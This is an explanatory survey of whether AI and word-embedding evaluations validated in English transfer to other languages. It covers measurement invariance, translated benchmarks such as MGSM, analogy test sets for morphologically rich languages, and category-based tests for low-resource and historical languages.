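# Whether AI evaluations and probes validated in English work in other languages

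## What it means for a test to transfer from English to another language

Language models are AI systems that learn from large collections of text and then answer questions, write and translate. Developers and researchers test them with exam questions, requests the model should refuse, and measurements of the numbers a model computes while processing a sentence. Researchers developed most of these tests and checked the results in English, and later translated the items or applied the method unchanged to languages such as Hindi, Finnish or Swahili.

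A test transfers to another language when its scores support the same conclusions there as in English. Validity usually means the degree to which a test score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. Checking a test in English establishes its validity only for English. Whether a test transfers can depend on what kind of test it is, because different kinds rely on different features of language.

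### What the tests examine

A word embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that represents a word. A program learns it from the contexts in which the word occurs, so "hospital" and "clinic", which occur near similar words, get similar lists. The embedding methods of the early 2010s gave each word one fixed list. Current language models also compute new numbers, called activations, for every piece of a text at each layer. Activations depend on the surrounding words, so those for "bank" differ between "the bank raised its rates" and "we sat on the bank".

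A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as a sentence's tense, from a model's activations. A researcher might run a thousand labelled sentences through the model, train the classifier on the activations from eight hundred of them, and count how often it picks the right tense for the other two hundred. A high count means that the activations carry information about tense.

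Before a model processes text, a tokeniser cuts it into pieces from a fixed list. It might leave "house" whole and split "unhappiness" into "un", "happi" and "ness". Tokeniser fertility is the average number of pieces per word, and it tends to be higher in languages that the tokeniser's designers had little text for. Some tests compare the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences. Kumar (2026) points out in *Lost in Translation*, an audit of social bias in ten models, that scores from these tests are never in exactly the same units in two languages, because tokenisers cut languages differently.

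Researchers also distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic tests. An intrinsic test examines a representation directly, for example by checking whether the nearest neighbours of "cat" include "dog". An extrinsic test measures how well the representation serves a real task, such as finding people's names in a newspaper. Nooralahzadeh (2020), in *Low-Resource Adaptation of Neural NLP Models*, tested embeddings from oil and gas texts both ways, by looking at which words they placed close together and by using them in a program that classifies sentences from the same field.

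Two separate properties of a language matter for all these tests: how many forms its words take and how much text is available for training models. In a morphologically rich language, one word has many inflected forms. In Finnish, *talo*, "house", becomes *talossa*, "in the house", and *talossani*, "in my house", and a single noun can have hundreds of such forms. A low-resource language has little text for training models. Finnish is morphologically rich but not very poor in data. Yoruba, which tens of millions of people speak in Nigeria and Benin, is low-resource but has little inflection: the verb *lọ*, "go", has the same form whatever its subject, and small separate words mark tense and plural. Telugu, a major language of southern India, has both rich inflection and comparatively little training text. If a test fails in Telugu, the failure alone is not enough to determine which property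 caused it.

Studies define "low-resource" differently. Nooralahzadeh applies the term to languages, specialised subjects and genres with little annotated data, meaning text that people have labelled for a task. Kumar groups languages roughly by how much text is available, placing Korean in the high group, Hindi and Arabic in the middle and Swahili in the lowest.

### A weaker model or a weaker test

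Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of questions correctly in English and 50% in a Telugu translation. The translation may be faultless and the model may understand Telugu less well. Or the model may be just as capable in Telugu, but 37.5% of the translated questions are broken, because a mistranslated quantity changes the right answer or the scoring program marks a correct answer wrong. If the model gets credit for 80% of the sound questions and none of the broken ones, its score is 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, or 50%.

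A model's score is roughly *p* × *v*, where *p* is its success rate on sound questions and *v* is the share of questions that are sound. The score alone doesn't determine either value. A score of 50% could mean *p* = 0.5 with *v* = 1, *p* = 0.8 with *v* = 0.625, or *p* = 0.625 with *v* = 0.8. More Telugu training text might help in the first case, but it wouldn't fix the broken questions in the second.

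Something close to the broken-test case has happened with MGSM, a standard benchmark of 250 school mathematics problems that professional translators put into ten languages. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5 scored 97.6% on it in English but 80.0% in French, even though French text is plentiful. The scoring program expected English number formats and misread French ones, such as 2.000 for two thousand. Fixing this raised the French score by 10 points, and correcting faulty questions added another 8.4. The English score also rose slightly, leaving a gap of 1.2 points, or three questions, down from 17.6. The same model's Telugu score rose from 92.4% to 99.6%, level with English.

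Peter and colleagues looked for errors in questions that most strong models failed, then retranslated or reworded those questions until models could solve them. This could also have removed some questions that were sound but hard. Fixing the number formats does not carry this risk, and it accounts for more than half of the French gain. For smaller models, part of the gap with English remained after all the repairs. GPT-5 Nano scored 90.0% in Telugu and 97.6% in English.

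*XLGoBench* (Jain, Jyothi and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that lower scores outside English can reflect a model that is weaker in those languages. It generates puzzles from about five sentence templates per prompt, so that native speakers could check every template. On small puzzles, all four models tested scored close to 100% in every language, which suggests that the wording was clear. As the puzzles grew, accuracy often fell sooner outside English. On a puzzle that asks for a ranking of players from their match results, Gemini 3 Flash's gap between English and Telugu reached about 35 points at its widest. Broken templates would have hurt the small puzzles too, so a real difference in the model is the better explanation. The same model showed no significant Telugu gap on a puzzle about chains of uncertain moves between states, so the difference does not extend to every task.

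A test can also overstate a model's ability in another language. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) describes a comparison in which 25 models answered the same reading-comprehension questions from the Belebele benchmark. They averaged 98.8% in English, 94.1% in the benchmark's human translations and 97.7% in translations by a language model. The machine translations may be easier for the models because they stay closer to English phrasing. Equal scores in two languages therefore need as much scrutiny as unequal ones. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) lists other factors that affect scores independently of a model's ability in the language, including how natural the items sound, how difficult they are and how well they fit the culture.

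### Three strengths of transfer

"The test works in Telugu" can mean three things. The weakest is that the test still measures the property its designers intended. A stronger meaning is that it also ranks models in the same order as in English. The strongest is that scores are comparable, so that 50% in Telugu indicates the same level of ability as 50% in English.

The table extends the invented example to three models, each assumed to be equally able in Telugu and English. Each of the last three columns shows a different fault in the Telugu test.

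| Model | English score | Telugu: every score 30 lower | Telugu: differences halved | Telugu: a different property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | 40 | 55 |
| B | 70 | 40 | 45 | 35 |
| C | 80 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Model C's score falls from 80 to 50 in every case. If every score is 30 points lower, a developer can still choose the best model and see by how much it leads. If the differences are halved, the models stay in the same order but the leads look too small. In the last column, the Telugu test might be measuring tolerance for clumsy translation, and a developer can't use its scores to judge the intended ability.

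Psychometrics, the study of mental and educational measurement, treats this problem under the name of measurement invariance: the condition under which two versions of a test measure the same thing on the same scale, so that their scores can be compared. *Position* (2025), which objects to giving AI systems tests designed for people, cites a formal definition by William Meredith from 1993:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

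Here X is the score, ξ is the underlying trait, y is a given amount of that trait, and g is the group, which for a translated test is the language version. The distribution of scores must be the same in every group for test-takers with the same amount of the trait.

In practice psychologists test weaker conditions one after another. They model the expected score on an item as τ + λη, where η is the trait, λ (the loading) is how strongly the item responds to it, and τ (the intercept) is the item's expected score at the average level of the trait, which the model sets to zero. Cintron, Matthay and McCoach (2023), in *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, set out the three usual levels:

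- Configural invariance requires the same traits and the same items belonging to each. Without it, comparing scores across groups makes no sense.
- Metric invariance adds equal loadings, so that a given difference in the trait produces the same difference in the score.
- Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts. Comparisons of average scores assume it.

The three strengths of transfer correspond only loosely to these levels. Configural invariance concerns structure, and a test can keep its structure while measuring the wrong thing in both languages. Metric invariance requires more than a stable order, as the column with halved differences shows. The "30 lower" column keeps the loadings but not the intercepts. A change in the ranking of AI models may also be correct, because one model can really be better than another in English and worse in Telugu. Researchers therefore need other evidence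 before they blame the test.

Surveys of people show that a questionnaire can meet some of these levels without meeting all of them. *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (2026) reports that all three levels held between an English questionnaire and its Chinese version. The comparative fit index, where 1 is a perfect fit, fell from 0.974 to 0.971 and then 0.964 as the researchers added the stricter conditions. Psychologists commonly accept a drop of up to 0.01 at each step. In *Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education*, which compares Turkish-speaking and English-speaking samples, the scales passed the configural and metric steps, but the index fell by between 0.023 and 0.061 at the scalar step. Correlations could still be compared across the two samples, but differences between their averages had to be interpreted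 with caution.

Researchers disagree about how strictly to require invariance. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values in language models' answers, recounts that the political scientist Christian Welzel rejects strict invariance as a requirement, and that another researcher found that Welzel's own index of values fails it across countries. Welzel and his colleagues prefer to check whether a measure correlates with other things as theory predicts. Defenders of invariance testing reply that such correlations already assume comparable scores. In AI evaluation, a test can transfer usefully without perfect invariance, but a claim that a model is 30 points worse in Telugu requires comparable scales.

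### Ways to check a test in a new language

The full statistical procedure needs many test-takers. Cintron and colleagues had answers from 30,215 adults, whereas Kumar audited ten models and Jain and colleagues audited four. People who evaluate AI therefore often use simpler checks, each of which detects only some faults.

One is an outside criterion, a second measure of the same ability that does not share the test's likely faults. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) reports that a model's translation quality is a strong first signal of its scores on a broad set of benchmarks. If the invented model translated well into and out of Telugu, there would be reason to doubt that its 50% reflected its ability. Translation quality is a sensible criterion for comprehension but a poor one for whether a model refuses dangerous requests, and the criterion itself has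 to be valid in Telugu.

Evaluators can also look at how individual questions behave. If the lost 30 points come from a cluster of questions that every model suddenly fails, mistranslation may be the cause. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, used 102 models and the eleven language versions of MGSM to estimate how hard each question was and how sharply it separated strong models from weak ones. On a scale where 1 means the questions rank in the same order in every language and values near 0 mean chance, agreement was 0.53 for difficulty and only 0.19 for separation. So a question that is hard in English tends to be hard in other languages, but one that separates strong models from weak ones in English often doesn't do so elsewhere. To find faulty questions, Dhar and colleagues used those with the most stable difficulty as a fixed reference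 and looked for others whose difficulty shifted relative to it. This method can't detect a stiff translation that makes every question harder by the same amount, because no single question stands out.

Controls for surface cues check whether a test succeeded in English only through some accident of wording. A probe for harmful requests, for example, may detect the word "bomb" rather than harm. To find this out, researchers can test the probe on harmless sentences containing the same word, or compare it with a classifier that uses only the words and not the model's activations. Translation can also remove the cue an item depends on. Kumar had to discard 37 translated items, mostly because the target language does not mark gender on pronouns, so the stereotyped and counter-stereotyped versions became identical.

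The last check is a baseline that repeats the procedure without changing the language. Kumar machine-translated English items into German, Finnish or Japanese and back again, then scored the reworded English. On a bias score that runs from 0 to 1, rewording alone typically produced a gap of 0.008 between average scores. The drop from English to Spanish was 0.007, so an auditor has no grounds for calling the Spanish result different. The drop to Hindi was 0.030, well above the baseline. Kumar also planted artificial shifts in the data to measure how often the statistical test detected them. With about 360 items per language, it detected a shift of 0.04 in 70% of runs and a shift of 0.02 in 19%, so an audit of this size can easily miss a small but real difference between two languages.

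## Word analogy tests in languages with many word forms

Researchers have used word analogies since 2013 as a quick intrinsic test of word embeddings. Each question has the form "a is to b as c is to d", as in "man is to woman as king is to queen", and a program has to find d from the other three words. Mikolov, Chen and colleagues published the English question set that most later sets adapt in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013).

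The program subtracts the vector of a from the vector of b and adds the vector of c. If the difference between "woman" and "man" matches the difference between "queen" and "king", the sum lands near "queen". The program then compares the sum with every word in its vocabulary by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It leaves out the three input words and returns the nearest of the rest:

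answer = the word w, other than a, b and c, with the highest cos(w, b − a + c)

Researchers call this 3CosAdd because, for vectors of length 1, it amounts to adding and subtracting three cosines. A variant, 3CosMul, multiplies and divides them, so that one large similarity can't dominate. *Evaluation of Greek Word Embeddings* (Outsios, Karatsalos and colleagues, 2019) found 3CosMul slightly better in most cases on Greek embeddings.

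An answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the expected word. Mikolov and colleagues acknowledged that synonyms therefore count as mistakes, and that 100% accuracy was probably impossible because their models had no information about word structure.

The English set usually known as the Google set has 19,544 questions, of which 8,869 are semantic, such as capitals and their countries, and 10,675 are syntactic, such as singulars and plurals. The set is less varied than its size suggests, because its creators listed word pairs by hand and then combined them with one another. A list of 68 American cities and their states produced about 2,500 questions. *SubGram* (2018) counts only 313 distinct pairs behind all the syntactic questions. The Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS) has 99,200 questions, 2,480 for each of 40 relations. Abdou, Kulmizev and Ravishankar (2018) explain in *MGAD* that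 BATS leaves out words that can be more than one part of speech, such as "walk".

### A Hungarian question that fails with the right country

*Comparison of distributed language models on medium-resourced languages* (Makrai, 2015) presents a Hungarian counterpart of the Google set. In one question, Budapest is to *Magyarország* (Hungary) as Helsinki is to *Finnország* (Finland). Hungarian writes "in Finland" as a single word, *Finnországban*, whereas English leaves "Finland" unchanged. An embedding program that works with whole words therefore gives *Finnországban* a separate vector from *Finnország*.

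A made-up example with three-number vectors shows what can go wrong. The first number is positive for Finland and negative for Hungary, the second is high for countries and low for cities, and the third is high for words that often tell where something happened. Suppose Budapest is (−2, 0, 0), *Magyarország* is (−2, 2, 1) and Helsinki is (2, 0, 1). Then *Magyarország* minus Budapest (b − a) is (0, 2, 1), and adding Helsinki gives (2, 2, 2).

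| Word | Meaning | Invented vector | Cosine similarity to (2, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Finnországban* | in Finland | (2, 2, 3) | 0.980 |
| *Finnország* | Finland | (2, 2, 1) | 0.962 |
| Helsinki | Helsinki (excluded as an input) | (2, 0, 1) | 0.775 |

The program returns *Finnországban* ("in Finland"). This names the right country in the wrong form, so it scores zero, just as "Brazil" or "table" would. English has no such competing form because "in" is a separate word.

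*Multilingual Culture-Independent Word Analogy Datasets* (Ulčar, Vaik and colleagues, 2020) describes related errors in real Slovene embeddings. Given Stockholm, *Švedska* (Sweden) and *Bejrut* (Beirut), the program returned *Bejrutu*, another case form of Beirut, instead of *Libanon* (Lebanon). The exclusion rule had removed *Bejrut* but not its other forms. Given Oslo, *Norveška* (Norway) and Canberra, the program returned the adjective "Australian" instead of "Australia". *Norveška* is also a form of the adjective "Norwegian", so the question was ambiguous.

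Ulčar and colleagues also scored an answer as correct if the right word was among the ten nearest words. Under this looser rule, Slovene accuracy on capitals rose from 28% to 81%, and English accuracy from 95% to 98%. The rule accepts near misses of every kind, so inflection doesn't explain all of the Slovene gain. On superlatives, Slovene reached only 52% under the same rule, against 100% for English. Some of those errors were in meaning. For example, given "hard", the program returned "soft" instead of "hardest".

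### What translation does to the questions

An exact-match test requires one correct word per question, but a translated question may have several or none. Greek nationality adjectives, unlike English ones, have masculine and feminine forms. Outsios and colleagues made a category for each, and all seven of their models scored higher on the masculine one, so if a translator had kept a single category, the choice of gender would have changed the score. Abdou and colleagues describe a similar problem in Hindi, where a question about a third-person verb and its infinitive has several correct answers unless it also specifies gender and aspect. They also machine-translated the Google set's questions about capitals and found mismatched grammatical cases in every language. One Russian question paired Tokyo in its dictionary form with *Parizhe*, the form of Paris used after "in".

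The opposite problem arises when a single word becomes a phrase. Slovene *dražji* is "more expensive" in English. Ulčar and colleagues had to replace the pair because the sets allow only single words. Jiang, Hsieh and colleagues (2018, *Learning Word Embeddings for Low-resource Languages by PU Learning*) machine-translated the Google set into Czech, Danish and Dutch and discarded every question in which a word became several. Their three training methods scored 9–10% in Czech and 31–39% in English, even though the Czech embeddings had twice as much training text. They used the translated sets only to compare methods within a language, which is safer than comparing languages. But the method that came first in English came second in both Danish and Czech, so the test may not preserve the ranking of methods across languages.

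Another difficulty is that embedding programs keep only words that occur often enough, and a morphologically rich language spreads a word's occurrences over many forms, so some forms are too rare to be kept. Using the 200,000 most frequent words in each language, Ulčar and colleagues could run 97% of their English questions but only 64% of the Finnish ones, and they dropped the rest. Venekoski and Vankka (2017), in *Finnish resources for evaluating language model semantics*, counted questions with missing words as errors.

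Whether researchers drop questions with missing words or count them as errors can change which embedding scores higher. On the Greek syntactic questions, Outsios and colleagues compared one of their own embeddings with one trained on Wikipedia and general web text. The Wikipedia and web embedding won by 69% to 66% when they dropped those questions, but lost by 49% to 54% when they counted them as errors. Missing words also affect the Russian results of Abdou and colleagues. Word2vec, which learns by predicting neighbouring words, scored 28.2%, and GloVe, which learns from counts of words that occur together, scored 18.3%. Abdou and colleagues suggest that GloVe may represent rare case forms badly. But the word2vec vocabulary covered only 55.2% of the questions, while the GloVe vocabulary covered 81.5%. Counting uncovered questions as wrong gives 15.6% for word2vec and 14.9% for GloVe, so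 there is almost no difference left for rare case forms to explain.

A translated set also omits grammatical features that English lacks. Abdou and colleagues mention case and animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things that affects some Russian noun endings. A Finnish embedding could do well on a translated test without being tested on Finnish cases.

The semantic questions also depend on general knowledge. American cities and states are common in English text but much rarer in other languages, so Venekoski and Vankka wrote 1,037 Finnish questions instead of translating the English set. Their questions include a category of ice hockey teams and their cities. They also warn that an embedding can reproduce its training text faithfully and still fail a question if the people who wrote the text think, for example, that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Currencies are a poor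 category in any language because many countries share the euro or the dollar. *SART* (Khusainova, Khan and Ramírez Rivera, 2019) reports 5% accuracy on currencies in Tatar, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia, and 4% in English.

### Test sets built for other languages

Several teams responded by building analogy sets around the grammar of each language. The accuracy figures below exclude questions with words missing from the embeddings' vocabulary. They come from different embeddings and different questions, so they cannot be used to rank the languages.

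| Set | Languages | Questions | How the team built it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdou and colleagues | Arabic, Russian, Hindi | 20,000; 47,500; 27,500 | Automatically, from text with grammatical labels | 28%, 28% and 38% with word2vec |
| Ulčar and colleagues | Nine, including English, Finnish and Slovene | About 18,400 to 20,100 per language | Wrote it in Slovene, then translated it, with checks by native speakers | On capitals, from 28% in Slovene to 95% in English |
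| Outsios and colleagues | Greek | 39,174 | Extended the Google categories with Greek ones | 69% for the best of seven models |
| Khusainova and colleagues | Tatar | 30,144 | Combined eight familiar categories with 26 others | 43% for the best of three models, averaged over categories |

Abdou and colleagues avoided translation by writing templates such as "singular noun in the dative, same noun in the nominative", searching automatically labelled text for matching words, and keeping the fifty most frequent pairs for each template. This method easily covers the Russian case system, but it couldn't cover Arabic case because ordinary Arabic text leaves out the marks that show it. A native speaker checked each set for correctness. The team says validity is harder to judge because their choice of forms was partly arbitrary.

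As a check, the paper compares an English set generated in the same way with the grammatical half of BATS. Three embeddings had similar scores on the two sets: 70% and 68% for word2vec, 68% and 63% for GloVe, and 64% and 68% for LexVec. The paper calls this a strong correlation, but three embeddings are very few for such a claim, and GloVe scores higher than LexVec on one set and lower on the other.

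The English version of the nine-language set was translated from Slovene, the reverse of the usual direction. English still came first in six of the 14 categories it shares with the other languages, so translation did not put it at an obvious disadvantage. The single-word rule may even have helped by limiting the English comparatives to adjectives that take "-er", on which English scored 97%. Some categories also have the same name but different content across languages. "Present to other tense" uses a participle in English, a feminine past form in Slovene and a future form in Latvian. English scored 33% on this category and Finnish 83%, but because of such differences, the gap doesn't show that Finnish embeddings represent tense better.

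The Tatar study comes closest to a matched comparison. Khusainova and colleagues trained embeddings on 126 million words in each language and tested English on the original Google set. With fastText, a method that builds word vectors partly from short sequences of letters, average accuracy on syntactic questions was 49% in Tatar and 65% in English. They attribute some of this gap to harder Tatar categories, such as noun cases. Results were mixed in the categories that both tests share. Accuracy was higher in Tatar on the past tense (88% vs. 57%) but lower on plural nouns (42% vs. 76%) and superlatives (33% vs. 76%). However, Tatar normally forms superlatives with a separate word for "most", so the single-word rule left only 30 superlative pairs of an unusual type.

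### How much of the Hungarian gap lies in the test

In *Investigating sub-word embedding strategies for the morphologically rich and free phrase-order Hungarian*, Döbrössy, Makrai and colleagues (2019) state that accuracy on semantic analogies is 50–75% lower in Hungarian than in English. This is a relative drop, so an English score of 60% would correspond to a Hungarian score between 15% and 30%. It does not cover grammatical questions, where they found the embeddings did quite well. The paper does not include an English experiment with matched text and settings, so readers cannot use it to check the size of the drop.

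Their own experiments used 70 million words of Hungarian web text, mostly from online newspapers. In one, they replaced every word with its lemma, or dictionary form, before training, so *Finnországban* became *Finnország*. Semantic accuracy rose by 75%. If that gain applied across the whole reported range, a 50% drop would shrink to about 12%, and a 75% drop to about 56%.

This gain may not come entirely from fairer scoring. Using lemmas removes the competing inflected forms from the vocabulary, which fixes a fault in the test. It also pools the occurrences of all of a word's forms during training, which gives the embedding more data about each word and may improve it. Researchers could separate the two effects by keeping the original embeddings and accepting any inflected form of the expected word.

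Even the best lemma-based embedding answered only 38% of the semantic questions correctly. Its accuracy was 66% on well-known capitals, 40% on the longer list of capitals, 18% on Hungarian counties and their main towns, and 6% on currencies. Döbrössy and colleagues report a reviewer's objection that such questions test knowledge of the world more than word meanings. An embedding trained on a newspaper corpus that rarely mentions a distant capital will score low in any language.

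Makrai had earlier found a smaller gap with about 1.5 billion words of Hungarian. Hungarian scored 38.5% on semantic questions, against a published English score of 58%, a relative drop of about a third. On grammatical questions, Hungarian scored 63% and English 61%. The semantic score comes from only 699 questions, which Makrai suspected were too hard. Analogies also require a large training corpus. *A Comparative Analysis of Static Word Embeddings for Hungarian* (2025) compares Hungarian embeddings again with newer models.

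Results for Russian give stronger evidence that the choice of test matters. Romanov and Khusainova (2021), in *Evaluation of Morphological Embeddings for English and Russian Languages*, tested the same fastText embeddings on two sets of Russian grammatical questions. The embeddings scored 59% on a partial translation of the Google set and 37% on the set by Abdou and colleagues, so the 22-point difference must come from the questions. English fastText embeddings scored 75% on the Google set's syntactic questions and 33% on BATS. Russian is therefore 16 points behind English on the Google sets but slightly ahead on the other two. The second comparison is unfair because BATS also includes questions about meaning, but it shows that one can conclude little from a single gap between two languages.

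Some of the difference remains when the questions are more similar across languages. On the semantic part of the Google set, word2vec scored 65% in English and 39% in the Russian translation, after training on five gigabytes of Wikipedia in each language. Cyrillic letters take up twice as much storage as Latin ones, so the Russian embeddings were probably trained on less text. The evidence suggests that the 50–75% figure for Hungarian overstates the weakness of the embeddings, but doesn't show by how much.

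### Problems with the English original

All these comparisons treat the English score as a sound reference. Schluter (2018) argues in *The word analogy testing caveat* that the test is distorted in English too.

A low analogy score is weak evidence of a bad embedding, partly for theoretical reasons. Embedding programs place words with similar contexts close together, so "Dane" and "Frenchman" end up in one group and "Danish" and "French" in another. This principle doesn't require "Dane" to have the same position relative to "Danish" as "Frenchman" has to "French". If someone swapped the vectors of "Dane" and "Frenchman", the average similarity within their group would stay the same, but the analogies would fail. An embedding could therefore represent similarity well and still do badly on the test. Analogies need not arise only by luck, though, because "Dane" presumably shares more contexts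 with "Danish" than "Frenchman" does, which limits where training can place it.

Schluter also measured how much the English score depends on how researchers run the test. GloVe embeddings with 300 numbers per word scored 71.9% on the Google set, but only 19.4% when the input words were allowed as answers. When the program returned an input word, it was c, the partner of the expected answer, 99% of the time. The vectors of a and b are often so close that b − a is nearly zero, so c + b − a stays close to c. Another convention is to scale all vectors to length 1 before testing. Without this scaling, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 65.3% for the 300-number embeddings and from 46.2% to 20.6% for embeddings with 50 numbers per word.

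Excluding the input words is defensible because nobody would answer "man is to woman as king is to" with "king". But if the nearest neighbour of "computer" is "computers", the rule lets the program answer a question about plurals correctly even when b − a contributes almost nothing. The rule helps less in Slovene, where removing *Bejrut* leaves *Bejrutu*, another case form of the same name, as the next candidate. An English program that stays just as close to "Beirut" has no other case form to return, so its next candidate may well be "Lebanon". This advantage could explain some of the gap between English and morphologically rich languages, but its size is unknown, and Schluter tested only English.

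The analogy test had not been validated in English before it was translated. Mikolov and colleagues hypothesized that its scores should correlate with usefulness in some applications. Makrai compared several Hungarian embeddings and found no correlation between their scores on semantic analogies and their accuracy in translating words into English. A better translation of the Google set would remove mismatched cases and unfamiliar cities, but it would keep the exclusion rule and the exact-match scoring, so it would still be unclear what a high score means in either language.

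## Nearest-neighbour, similarity and association tests

Other intrinsic tests use cosine similarity alone, without the arithmetic of analogies. To find a word's nearest neighbours, a program ranks the rest of the vocabulary by similarity to it and returns the top few, often ten. A researcher can then judge the list, or a program can score it against a list of expected words.

In an inflected language, some of a word's nearest neighbours are other forms of the same word. Finnish *talossa* ("in the house") is a likely neighbour of *talo* ("house"), because the two share many contexts and, in fastText, many letter sequences. *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?* (Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg, 2019) lists nearest neighbours for Italian and German words. The ten nearest neighbours of Italian *vaso* ("jar") include its plural, *vasi*, and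 its diminutive, *vasetto*. The ten for German *Welt* ("world") include two forms of "wisest", *klügste* and *klügsten*, presumably because German writers often describe someone as the wisest person in the world.

### What counts as a good neighbour

Inflected neighbours are a fault only for some purposes. A search engine searching for documents about houses benefits from finding every form of *talo*, while a thesaurus needs different words. A program that labels the case and number of each word benefits from neighbours with the same case and number, whatever they mean. *Morphological Word Embeddings* (Cotterell and Schütze, 2019) gives an English example in which "ice" resembles "cold" in topic, "fire" in part of speech and "icy" in root.

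Their measure, MorphoSim, deals only with grammatical resemblance. It represents each grammatical analysis of a word as a row of ones and zeros, one for each feature such as "dative" or "plural". It then counts the features on which a word and its neighbours differ:

MorphoSim(w) = the sum, over the k nearest neighbours w′ of w, of the smallest d(m, m′)

Here m and m′ are possible analyses of w and w′, and d is the number of features on which m and m′ differ. Cotterell and Schütze print a minus sign before the sum, but they treat lower values as better in their results, which fits the formula without the sign.

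German *Stadt* ("city") is feminine singular and can be in any of the four cases, while *Städten* ("cities") is dative plural. Their closest analyses, dative singular and dative plural, differ on two features because singular and plural count as separate features. *Suppe* ("soup") has the same possible analyses as *Stadt*, so its distance from *Stadt* is zero. By this measure, "soup" is a better neighbour of "city" than "cities" is.

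Cotterell and Schütze trained embeddings on 200,000 words of German newspaper text and gave their own program the grammatical tags for half of them. A classifier that predicted each word's most frequent tag from its vector was right 45% of the time on words whose tags the program had not seen, compared with 15% using word2vec. The new embeddings also did better on MorphoSim. These results make them promising for grammatical labelling, but Cotterell and Schütze did not test whether words with similar meanings stayed close together.

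### Two category tests for small corpora

Stringham and Izbicki (2020), in *Evaluating Word Embeddings on Low-Resource Languages*, wanted a test to help researchers choose training settings for languages with very little text. They argue that analogies are unsuitable for two reasons. First, analogies need a large corpus, and if every embedding scores zero, the scores cannot be used to choose between them. Second, some analogies may make no sense in the language. "London is to England as Paris is to France" translates easily into Middle English, but Stringham and Izbicki say medieval speakers had no concept of nations and capitals.

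Their replacements, Topk and OddOneOut, need only lists of words from the same category, such as fruits or cities. Topk measures how many of a word's k nearest neighbours belong to its own category. For a category i with n words, the score is:

Topk(k, i) = (1/n) × the sum, over the words c in category i, of (the number of c's k nearest neighbours in category i) / k

The final score is the average over all categories. Here is an invented Finnish example with a category of four cities and k = 2:

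| City | Two nearest neighbours | Share in the category list |
|---|---|---|
| Helsinki | Turku, *Helsingissä* ("in Helsinki") | 1/2 |
| Turku | Tampere, *Turussa* ("in Turku") | 1/2 |
| Tampere | Turku, Oulu | 1 |
| Oulu | *Oulussa* ("in Oulu"), *Oulun* ("of Oulu") | 0 |

The Topk score is (1/2 + 1/2 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. All eight neighbours name a city in the category, but half of the neighbours count as errors because the list contains only dictionary forms. Topk therefore has the same weakness in inflected languages as exact-match scoring of analogies.

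OddOneOut takes k words from a category, adds one word w from outside it, and checks whether the program can pick out the added word:

μ = (w + s₁ + … + sₖ) / (k + 1)

answer = the word x among these k + 1 words with the lowest cos(x, μ)

Suppose Helsinki is (3, 1), Turku is (4, 1), Tampere is (4, 2) and the added word, *keitto* ("soup"), is (1, 4). Their average μ is (3, 2), and their cosine similarities to μ are 0.965, 0.942, 0.992 and 0.740. The program correctly picks *keitto* because its similarity is the lowest. A category's score is the share of such trials the program gets right. Stringham and Izbicki used k = 3 and sampled 1,000 trials per category because trying every combination would take too long.

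OddOneOut suits inflected languages better because it compares only the words in the trial instead of searching the whole vocabulary. Inflection can still cause an occasional error because the test draws the added word from anywhere in the vocabulary outside the category list. A trial could present *Helsingissä* ("in Helsinki") as the word that doesn't belong with three cities.

### How much text the tests need

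To compare the tests, Stringham and Izbicki shuffled the articles in a 2-billion-word copy of English Wikipedia and cut slices from it, each twice as long as the one before. They trained word2vec on every slice with the same settings. The analogy questions and the 28 categories for the new tests, such as capitals or countries, all came from the Google set. Scores on Topk and OddOneOut began to rise on smaller slices than analogy scores did.

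Stringham and Izbicki point out that this is to be expected, since the new tests require less knowledge. An embedding can pass them by placing Paris among the capitals, without linking it to France. When they broke down the full-corpus results by category, they found no apparent relation between the three tests. A category with a high analogy score could have a low Topk score. The new tests are more sensitive when text is scarce, but they do not measure the same thing as analogies.

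This comparison also only simulates scarcity. Stringham and Izbicki criticise earlier researchers for testing methods on small samples of English instead of real low-resource languages, and cite evidence that such simulations overestimate performance. Their own slices have standard spelling, a wide range of topics and few forms per word. A real small corpus might consist mainly of one Bible translation, with each noun spread over a dozen forms. The experiment supports using the tests with little text, but it does not test the effect of rich inflection.

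The evidence that Topk and OddOneOut scores predict usefulness comes from emoji. An earlier team trained vectors for 1,661 emoji but found only six meaningful emoji analogies, so it labelled a test set by hand. Stringham and Izbicki instead built their tests from the categories in the Unicode standard. They varied the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the vectors. Scores on Topk, OddOneOut and the hand-labelled test all peaked at a rate of about 0.0008, which also gave the best results in classifying the sentiment of messages. This checks the scores against a practical task, but only in a single setting, and emoji have no inflection.

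### Sixteen extinct languages

Stringham and Izbicki then applied the tests to 18 historical languages. For each they tried the same 100 random combinations of settings and kept the one with the best combined score. They report success in 16 languages, with corpora from 1,813 to 41 million words. Malayalam and Classical Arabic were the exceptions. The scores of the chosen embeddings were low:

| Language | Words in the corpus | OddOneOut | Topk |
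|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient Hebrew | 41,378,460 | 6.5% | 0.6% |
| Ancient Greek | 37,868,209 | 19.0% | 1.8% |
| Latin | 17,777,429 | 15.3% | 6.5% |
| Sanskrit | 4,042,204 | 13.9% | 0.9% |
| Old English | 104,011 | 0.0% | 0.05% |
| Old Gujarati | 1,813 | 0.0% | 2.9% |

Even Ancient Greek scores below the 25% expected from guessing at random among four words, probably because a trial counts as a failure if any of its words is missing from the vocabulary. The test lists come from Wikidata, the public database behind Wikipedia. Wikidata supports 581 languages but often lacks a name for an item in a given language. For example, Hebrew is the only language in the study with an entry for the minor biblical figure Hilkiah. Many entries are also phrases rather than single words. The scores therefore depend heavily on how well Wikidata and the corpus cover the categories, and they can't be used to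 rank the languages.

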